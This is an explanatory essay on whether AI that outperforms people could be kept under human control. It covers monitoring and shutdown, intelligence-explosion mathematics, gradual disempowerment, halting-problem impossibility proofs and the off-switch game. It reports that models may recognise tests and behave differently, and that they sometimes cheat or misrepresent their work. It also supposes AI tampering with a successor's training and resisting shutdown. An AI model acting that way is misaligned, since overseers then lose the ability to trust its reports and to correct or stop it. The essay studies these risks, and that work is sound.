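# Could AI that exceeds human ability in reasoning, programming and research be controlled, and what should policy do while nobody knows?

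## What would it mean to control machines that outperform us?

The control problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is the question of whether people could keep authority over machines that reason, write software and do research better than they do. Mathematicians raised it in the early years of electronic computing. It became a practical question in the 2020s, when companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google built general-purpose systems that match or beat specialists at some intellectual tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable of these systems at a given time. Nobody has yet shown whether systems far better than people at all such tasks would stay under human control, and governments and companies have to decide what to do in the meantime.

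### Control and alignment

Control is people's ability to monitor, correct, limit and stop an AI system, even if it pursues something they do not want. Alignment is how closely a system's own aims match what its developers or users intend. In many driving-school cars, the instructor has a second brake pedal, which gives them control over a reckless pupil but does not make the pupil less reckless. A careful pupil in a car without that pedal shares the instructor's aims, but the instructor has no control. Instructors prefer to have both a careful pupil and a second pedal because they sometimes misjudge pupils.

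A chess program aims at checkmate in the sense that its moves lead there from many different positions. Saying that a machine has aims in this sense does not imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best people in a stated field. The field matters, because chess programs have been superhuman since the late 1990s and no one lost control of anything as a result. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, used the word in roughly this sense in November 2026 when he wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", as Common Dreams reported. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and that regaining it is impossible or extremely difficult. An ordinary malfunction that ends when somebody switches the machine off does not count.

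### Seeing, correcting, limiting, stopping

A driving instructor normally drives better than the student. Each part of control becomes harder to be sure of when the one being supervised is more capable, as with AI that outperforms us.

Overseers first need to see what a system is doing, because every other part of control depends on it. They can record its outputs, the commands it runs and the reasoning it writes down before it answers, but even a complete record helps only as far as they can understand it. If the system uses a method they have never seen, they may be unable to tell whether it is a mistake or an improvement. The recorded behaviour may also differ from how the system usually behaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes behaviour that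 undermines control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. One of its examples is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use.

Correcting a system means changing it after a fault, usually through further training that rewards behaviour a judge approves of. The judge may be a person or another program. This training pushes the system towards sound answers when the judge can tell them from merely persuasive ones. Otherwise both earn the same reward, and the fault can survive in a form the judge overlooks.

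Limits restrict what a system can reach, such as files, networks, money and laboratory equipment. The people who design these limits can block only the routes they think of, and a system that is better than they are at finding software flaws may find one they missed. This concern has a practical basis, since AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) were behind several hacking incidents in 2026.

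Stopping an AI system requires more than a way to cut its power. Somebody has to notice the trouble in time, the order has to reach every running copy, and the people who give it have to be able to manage without the system. The more useful the system is, the more a hospital network or an army that has come to depend on it loses by switching it off.

An AI that outperforms people is not necessarily beyond their control. Company boards supervise engineers whose work they could not do. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. Overseers can also use other AI systems to help them, and frontier developers increasingly do so, even for safety tests. Casper and Mindermann warn that people may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight system itself.

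### Where the question came from

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, raised this question in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He thought that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener described how operators could lose control of a machine. It may act so fast that they cannot step in before the consequences are irreversible. Wiener argued that they then need to be very sure that the purpose they gave the machine is the purpose they really have. In today's terms, operators who lack control have to rely on alignment.

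I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could do the same. Good thought people would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how to control it.

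### How far the machines have come

None of the three had such a machine to examine. By mid-November 2026 the newest frontier models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly survey.

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence about reasoning, because an answer is right or wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI posted hundreds of solutions to previously unsolved problems, but confirming them could take some time, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

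A larger result followed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI together might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument, without a readable paper.

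The claim remained unverified for about a day, until the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement in the file, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. Volunteers therefore used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the version that experts had earlier vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof, and several separately written checking programs accepted it. The programs checked an inert export, out of reach of any malicious code in the source files.

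On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Alpöge steered the research towards a promising approach, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, though he wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He also acknowledged that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. This matters most for control, because it shows that people can be nearly certain the proof is correct before any of them understands it. That certainty comes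 from a formal statement of what counts as success, which most human purposes lack.

For programming, the best-known yardstick is the time horizon of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The typical time that people need for a task becomes its length. For each model METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. One can write the curve as

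P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. With β = 1, for instance, a model would finish a task of twice its horizon one time in three. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage. It is no measure of how long the model can work unattended, and agents usually finish much faster than people do.

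On this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about five hours. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, scored about twelve. The forecaster who describes this jump in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* had made a median guess of 24 hours for the best model at the end of 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

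The ceiling was a limit of the test. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and the suite had few that were long enough. Long tasks are also expensive to time because it means paying professionals to spend days on them. Of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest.

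*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's revision, published on 20 November, which uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Both figures are second-hand, from the news site The Information, and should be treated with some caution. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for the machines. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

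One large project shows how much work an overseer would have to check. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (copies that each take a part of the work) around the clock for eight days. The resulting system boots on a laptop and has its own core, drivers, file storage, windows and an installer. This is Anthropic's own account, relayed by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It covers one selected experiment and includes no failure rate.

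Results in research are more mixed, because much of research is deciding what is worth doing. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can train a system intensively on tasks where a program can check the answer, but there is no such check for choosing a research direction.

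Data from inside the companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the software that serves its models. These numbers imply that the agents have even odds of success on real tasks that take two or three hours, compared with about a week in METR's suite. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what the machines can do in practice and that the gap is widening. Part of the gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the project well would often need less time. Naam's point about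 the present level of ability still stands, although a success rate that doubles in seven months indicates substantial progress. METR attributes most of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's model development to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

No one has shown a system that outperforms people across all intellectual work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work tasks from the AI research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* uses a lower standard than superintelligence, that an AI be as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. It judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this standard but falls well behind people in important areas. So there is no superintelligence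 on which to test a method of control.

### Three kinds of not knowing

Decision-makers face different problems depending on what they do not know. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty by whether the odds are known. A throw of dice is a risk because everyone knows the odds, though nobody knows the outcome, so an insurer could price a bet on it.

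A choice is ambiguous when the odds themselves are unknown. Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), imagined an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single estimate of p, the probability of black, fits both choices. The first implies that p is below 1/3. The second implies that 2/3 is greater than 1/3 + (2/3 − p), so p must be above 1/3. These people avoid the bets with unknown odds, and whether that is a mistake or good sense is still disputed. Everyone accepts, though, that the urn holds 90 balls, and anyone who draws often enough, putting the ball back each time, will learn the mix.

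Deep uncertainty is usually defined as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. The definition is from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

A laboratory can count how often a given model breaks a given rule in a given test. How often the same model would break the rule in ordinary use is less certain, but more observation would narrow the estimate. The larger question, whether people could control AI that outperforms them at reasoning, programming and research together, falls under deep uncertainty, meaning that there is no agreed way to assign probabilities to the answers.

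There are no past cases from which to estimate how likely loss of control is, and if a trial ended that way, there might be no second trial. The figures given above are also consistent with three competing views. One is that greater ability opens more ways around human checks, so control weakens as systems improve. Another is that the same ability makes better checking tools, so control keeps pace. The third is that progress will stall on judgment before the gap becomes dangerous. More tests may not narrow the disagreement, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, a problem known as evaluation awareness. People who disagree about control also value the outcomes differently, for example when they weigh a later cure for a disease against a smaller chance of catastrophe.

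Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, would object that one can always name a number, and that anyone who has to act is using one implicitly. That is fair, and many experts do name numbers. But two people who start from different models can reason correctly from the same evidence and still reach very different probabilities, and they have no agreed observation that would settle who is right before the machine exists.

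## What could happen if machines did the research and made the decisions?

Much of the concern about control comes from the idea that AI could build better AI faster than people can follow. In automated AI research, AI systems design, test and train better AI systems. An intelligence explosion is a speed-up in which this research compresses years of AI progress into months or less. I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off. Economists who have since modelled the process find it could also fade out, depending on how much each generation of AI contributes to the next.

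### How the loop works

The loop begins when a developer hands part of its research to its current model. The model writes code, runs experiments and tests changes to the training method. The developer uses the changes that work to train a new model, which is more capable than the old one or needs less computing power to run. The new model then works on its successor. If it is more capable, each copy does better research, and if it needs less computing power, the same chips can run more copies. Either way, the developer gains research capacity without hiring anyone.

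AI can also help design better chips, but making them requires factories that take years to build. A developer can use better software almost at once, so most analyses focus on software.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large the automated workforce could become. Its 22 authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. Frontier companies now employ a few thousand human researchers. The paper allows for a tenfold error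 in either direction and assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

Several things slow the loop down. Researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. Extra researchers often duplicate one another's efforts. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some tasks may stay with people because machines do them badly. A frontier training run can also last three months or more, however good the researchers are.

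A single task that machines can't speed up can limit a whole project. If people have to do a fifth of the work at their usual speed, the project can go at most five times as fast, even if machines finish the rest instantly. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Decoder reported that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

### The arithmetic of acceleration

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, for instance how much useful work a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power. Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation:

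dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is research effort, λ measures the return to more effort, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting a multiple of A for E and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^(λ−β)

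where c is a constant. Every time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing.

Suppose that the first doubling takes four months. With λ−β = 0.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before: 4 months, then 3.5, then 3.0 and so on. The times shrink so quickly that even an endless series of them adds up to only 4/(1 − 0.871), or about 31 months. With λ−β = −0.2, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and the total has no limit. Ten doublings, which multiply A by about a thousand, work out as follows:

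| λ−β | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 1.1 months | 23 months |
| 0 | the same | 4 months | 40 months |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 14 months | 81 months |

The historical evidence points weakly towards acceleration. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of the ratio λ/β for three fields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, and any ratio above 1 means acceleration. Chan and colleagues average the results to λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

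In two of the three fields, though, the 90% interval includes ratios below 1. The value of λ is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1, since researchers get in one another's way. With the same ratio but λ set to 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

A bigger problem is that the data come from years when computing power grew rapidly. Some of the gains that the estimates credit to research may have come from larger computers, and those gains would stop if only the software improved. Other errors make the estimates too low. Most leave out the improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and they treat one brilliant researcher as equal to some number of mediocre ones.

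Taken literally, the accelerating case reaches infinite software quality after 31 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this result depends on assuming that every gain feeds back into research instantly. In practice, a developer has to build a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. If it is always at least three months, a developer can complete at most ten cycles in 31 months. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite.

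The curve can have a vertical asymptote, a date at which it becomes infinitely high, only if the generation time shrinks fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period. Trips of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on would all fit into one year, but trips of a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on would not fit into any finite period, because their sum grows without limit. Doubling times could shrink towards zero without producing an asymptote if each trip still took three months but brought more and more doublings.

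Ord thinks generation times would probably reach a minimum. Progress would speed up while they were getting shorter, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once they stopped, and level off as it approached some limit. This would still be hard to manage. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up stopped there, people would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

### How far the loop already runs

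Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. The evidence therefore has to come from inside the companies. The most direct figure is Anthropic's automation index, which indicates that by August 2026 AI systems were doing 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. However, Anthropic measured this itself, using its own models as raters.

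AI's share of the work also doesn't measure how fast research progresses. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company has estimated that AI would have to help its staff about ten times as much as it does to double the speed of overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and offers a guess that staff working about five times as fast would be enough. The estimates differ widely because nobody has good data on how much research depends on labour and how much on computing power.

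In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated whether the loop could already keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for this to happen. Since coding agents arrived, the increase has been about 9% per point. The loop therefore seems too weak to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

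This is a rough calculation that relies on reports of how much faster engineers work with AI. Two of the researchers who made it wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that they found no overwhelming evidence that any particular bottleneck would stop an acceleration, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid one. Ord's mathematics gives another reason for caution, because whether growth explodes depends on the whole future course of the loop. Measurements over a short period can therefore neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

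Rapid progress could also stall. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half of the computing power, AI can at most double overall efficiency, even if it reduces the computing power needed for its part to zero. Research as a whole could face a similar limit if AI became excellent at work that a program can check but stayed mediocre at choosing what to study.

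Today's systems still need people to step in. Chan and colleagues note that the systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that they cannot do some tasks at all. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% of improvement. The Decoder reported that six AI models, which could spend up to $10,000, made only small contributions. They started from a version that people had already improved 78 times, so few easy gains remained. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents in research to a robot that helps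 pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the farmer can infer little about the next harvest from a good first one.

Some results are more favourable. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have produced better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem. An automated system also wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

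It is unclear whether limits on computing power would prevent an explosion. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce one if testing new ideas takes ever larger experiments as models grow, but it might if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is consistent with the evidence but far from certain.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts chaired by Bengio, gives a similarly wide range for progress up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for example because data or energy run short. It could also continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically, for example if AI begins to accelerate AI research. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far, but growth can look exponential before it levels off.

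### What fast progress could bring

The main hope is that abundant research labour would speed up the rest of science. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort grows about 25-fold. The AI rate is so high because each year efficiency gains let the same chips do about ten times as much work and companies install about two and a half times as much hardware. If these trends continued, total research effort would grow at close to the AI rate once AI effort was as large as human effort.

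Mathematics and computer science would gain most, since researchers there can make progress by reasoning and simulation. Medicine would probably gain too, but researchers would still have to wait for patients to respond in clinical trials. Chan and colleagues think that AI could bring cures forward by years or decades, but acknowledge that experiments, supply chains and regulation might slow even superhuman systems. The best evidence that AI was speeding up cures would be new treatments that pass trials and reach patients sooner. Large numbers of papers or candidate drugs would be weaker evidence, because AI can produce those without solving the slower parts of the problem.

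People would not speed up along with the technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a scenario in which the events of the last century happened ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader. Some defences would also fall behind the threats. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas somebody has to make a vaccine and give it to each person.

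The same speed could lead to loss of control. As AI takes over more of the research, people have fewer chances to notice faults and gradually lose the skill to recognise them. A system with aims of its own could alter its successor's training data or code, and the successor could pass the change on. Ord adds that when each new model is a much larger step than the last, society has less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems before it faces very powerful ones.

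But the same workforce could also do safety research. AI may also surpass people in a few fields long before it does in general, which would leave more time to respond. To find out which effect is stronger, a developer could plant faults in its research pipeline and record what share its overseers catch as AI takes on more of the work. A falling share would support the fear of losing control, while a steady or rising one would be evidence against it. Outsiders would need to see the results, and Chan and colleagues propose reporting from inside the companies, among other policies.

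Even if people kept control of the machines, that control might belong to very few of them. A company three months ahead of its rivals has a modest lead today. If its research ran ten times as fast as theirs, the next three months would add 27 months to that lead, measured at today's pace. Chan and colleagues point out that existing checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everybody else. Governments and would-be autocrats also depend on officials and soldiers who can refuse to cooperate, and AI could reduce the need for them. A rival that expected to fall hopelessly behind might attack first.

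How far power would concentrate depends partly on how AI accelerates its own progress. Davidson (2025) argues that if it did so through software alone, one company or country would probably gain most of the power. If it also needed better chips and more factories, power would spread more widely, because many countries and industries help make them. A widening gap between the leader and its competitors would suggest that power was concentrating, especially if the leader kept its best models for itself. The danger would look smaller if competitors kept catching up within months.

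### Handing decisions over bit by bit

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose their influence without an intelligence explosion and without any machine breaking a rule. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This dependence gives people influence even where they have no formal vote.

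AI would weaken that dependence wherever it does the work better or more cheaply. A bank that lets AI decide on loans can undercut one that pays loan officers, which puts pressure on the second to follow. Each decision makes sense for the company, but if most income came from AI rather than wages, a government would depend less on its citizens' work and might pay less attention to their wishes. The changes also reinforce one another, because wealthy companies can spend money to influence politics and the media, which then make further automation easier.

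This differs from the loss of control that most safety research addresses. Every AI system might do what its owner asks, and every owner might be able to switch its system off, but a company or country that did so alone would fall behind its rivals. Making individual systems more obedient would not solve the problem.

Critics can reply that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, and that loyal AI advisers could help them defend their interests. People also kept political power through earlier waves of automation, although those waves created other work that only people could do. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly every role at once, including supervising and governing.

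The first signs would be hard to interpret. If managers, judges or doctors overruled an AI's recommendations less often, the recommendations might have improved, or people might have stopped checking them. A more useful test would be to give reviewers some recommendations known to be wrong. If they approved those too, their approval would have become a formality. Over a longer period, a fall in the share of national income going to wages, together with governments responding less to voters, would support the argument.

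### Why AI might spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect a much slower transformation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish advances in AI methods from the development of useful products and from changes in how organisations across the economy work. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines and retrained their staff.

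On this view, the pace of change depends on the institutions that adopt AI. A hospital, for example, has to show that a system is reliable, decide who is liable for its errors, connect it to old records and persuade doctors to use it. Faster AI research does not shorten these steps much. The delays also give people time to notice problems and write rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of human work to consist of supervising and directing AI. They think companies will have good reason to keep control of their systems, since a system that nobody can control is a poor product.

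The comparison with electricity is weak in one respect, because factory owners had to buy motors and rebuild, while AI reaches people through computers and phones they already own. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a related disagreement about AI research, in which some observers see the start of Good's feedback loop and others see ordinary tools, like the spreadsheets that replaced paper.

If scores on AI tests kept rising for years while productivity and working practices changed little, the slow view would gain support. It would lose support if hospitals, courts and banks let AI act without human approval soon after each new model came out. But slow adoption elsewhere would be weak evidence about AI companies, which can use a new model on the day they finish it. Cunningham and colleagues' model allows for the possibility that the abilities that improve AI research accelerate while those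 that matter to the wider economy lag behind. Most people might then see little change at work until an AI company was already internally using a system far more capable than the ones they knew.

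## Can it be proved that such machines can or cannot be controlled?

A proof could in principle settle whether a superhuman machine can be controlled before anyone builds one. Some researchers have published what look like proofs that control is impossible, and others have designed machines that would provably accept it. Each result rests on assumptions and applies to a real system only as far as that system meets them.

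### The halting problem

The best-known impossibility argument is in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021). It builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever.

Suppose a program called Halt could correctly predict whether any program, given any input, would finish or run forever. A programmer could then write a contrary program that reads another program's code and uses Halt to predict what that program does when given its own code. The contrary program runs forever if Halt predicts that the other program finishes, and stops if Halt predicts that the other program runs forever. When the contrary program is given its own code, it does the opposite of what Halt predicts, so Halt cannot exist.

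Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm can always tell whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.
2. Write a second program, HaltHarm. It takes any program T and any input I, and runs T on I in isolation, where T can't affect anything. If T finishes, HaltHarm then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T finishes. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step.
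4. Use Harm to check HaltHarm. If the answer is "harmful", T finishes. If the answer is "harmless", T runs forever.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that no program can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

Containing a machine can be defined as blocking its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allowing them otherwise. Under this definition, if a superintelligence could run any program that any computer can run, no procedure can decide correctly in every case whether to let it act.

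Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result beyond harm. No general procedure can decide which programs have a given property of behaviour, such as always obeying a stop command, if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem covers only behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that anyone can check a property of a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states. Alfonseca and colleagues add that there can't be a general test for superintelligence either, so people might not know when it had arrived.

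### What the proofs leave possible

These theorems rule out a checker that is right about every program, but a developer needs to check only one system and can choose which one to build. Engineers already prove that some software, such as that used for train scheduling, meets its specification by keeping the programs and their inputs simple enough to analyse.

A checker can also reject whatever it cannot verify. Suppose it approves a program only if it finds a proof of safety within an hour. Then it always finishes, and if its reasoning is sound, it never approves a program that violates the specification. If it cannot determine whether T finishes, it rejects HaltHarm. But it also rejects some safe programs, and it might reject every useful powerful AI system.

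Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input, which is far more than formal verification can handle. This is a serious objection to relying on formal verification, but it is a judgment about engineering and does not follow from the halting problem. They acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that nothing terrible will happen, but they doubt the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

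The theorems also assume unlimited running time. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no general method can decide whether an AI agent modified by an attacker will ever escape human correction. It also proves that a checker can efficiently certify safety over a limited number of steps, a case it calls a "decidable island".

Setting a limit doesn't always make checking practical. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal that checking an alignment property for all inputs is NP-hard, even for simple neural networks without loops. In the worst case, the time taken by every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A network with 300 yes-or-no inputs has about 10^90 possible input combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A developer could try to build a network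 that is easier to check than the worst case. According to the paper, narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, but guarantees for open-ended use are generally infeasible.

Another argument, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to proofs of alignment. Any consistent formal system rich enough to reason about a general-purpose computer includes ordinary arithmetic, so some true statements are unprovable in it. But the theorem does not imply that "this machine will obey its stop command" is one of them.

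### Yampolskiy's broader case

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can't fully control advanced AI and can at best make it safer. One of his arguments is that no machine can obey every possible order, because a machine ordered to disobey breaks the order whether it obeys or not. But people could see what a machine does, correct it, limit it and stop it without giving it such an order.

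He also argues that people cannot fully predict, understand or verify a system more intelligent than they are. They can still control a system they cannot predict, provided the limits on it hold. For example, a novice cannot predict a grandmaster's next move, but on a chess website the novice can be sure it will be legal, because the software rejects illegal moves. However, the website enforces a short, complete list of rules, and nobody has such a list for a machine with access to the internet and a laboratory.

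Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be 100% safe. The same is true of aircraft, which people accept, but the lack of a guarantee matters more when a failure can't be undone. If the chance of irreversible loss of control were 1% a year, the chance over a century would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The total could stay small if people could reduce the yearly risk quickly enough, and Yampolskiy's argument doesn't show that they couldn't.

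### A machine that leaves its off switch alone

Researchers who hope to make control possible have to deal with a machine's incentive to avoid being switched off. Whatever task a machine has, it can usually do more of it if it keeps running. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Its task gives it a reason to stay on, even if it has no fear of death.

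*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues including Dragan and Russell, proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

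Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who makes no mistakes would allow the action only when it is good, so waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by leaving the off switch alone, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

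Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e.

This is better than switching off only while e is below 3/7, or about 43%. The human can be wrong quite often before the robot does better by ignoring them. That tolerance shrinks as the robot becomes surer that the action is good:

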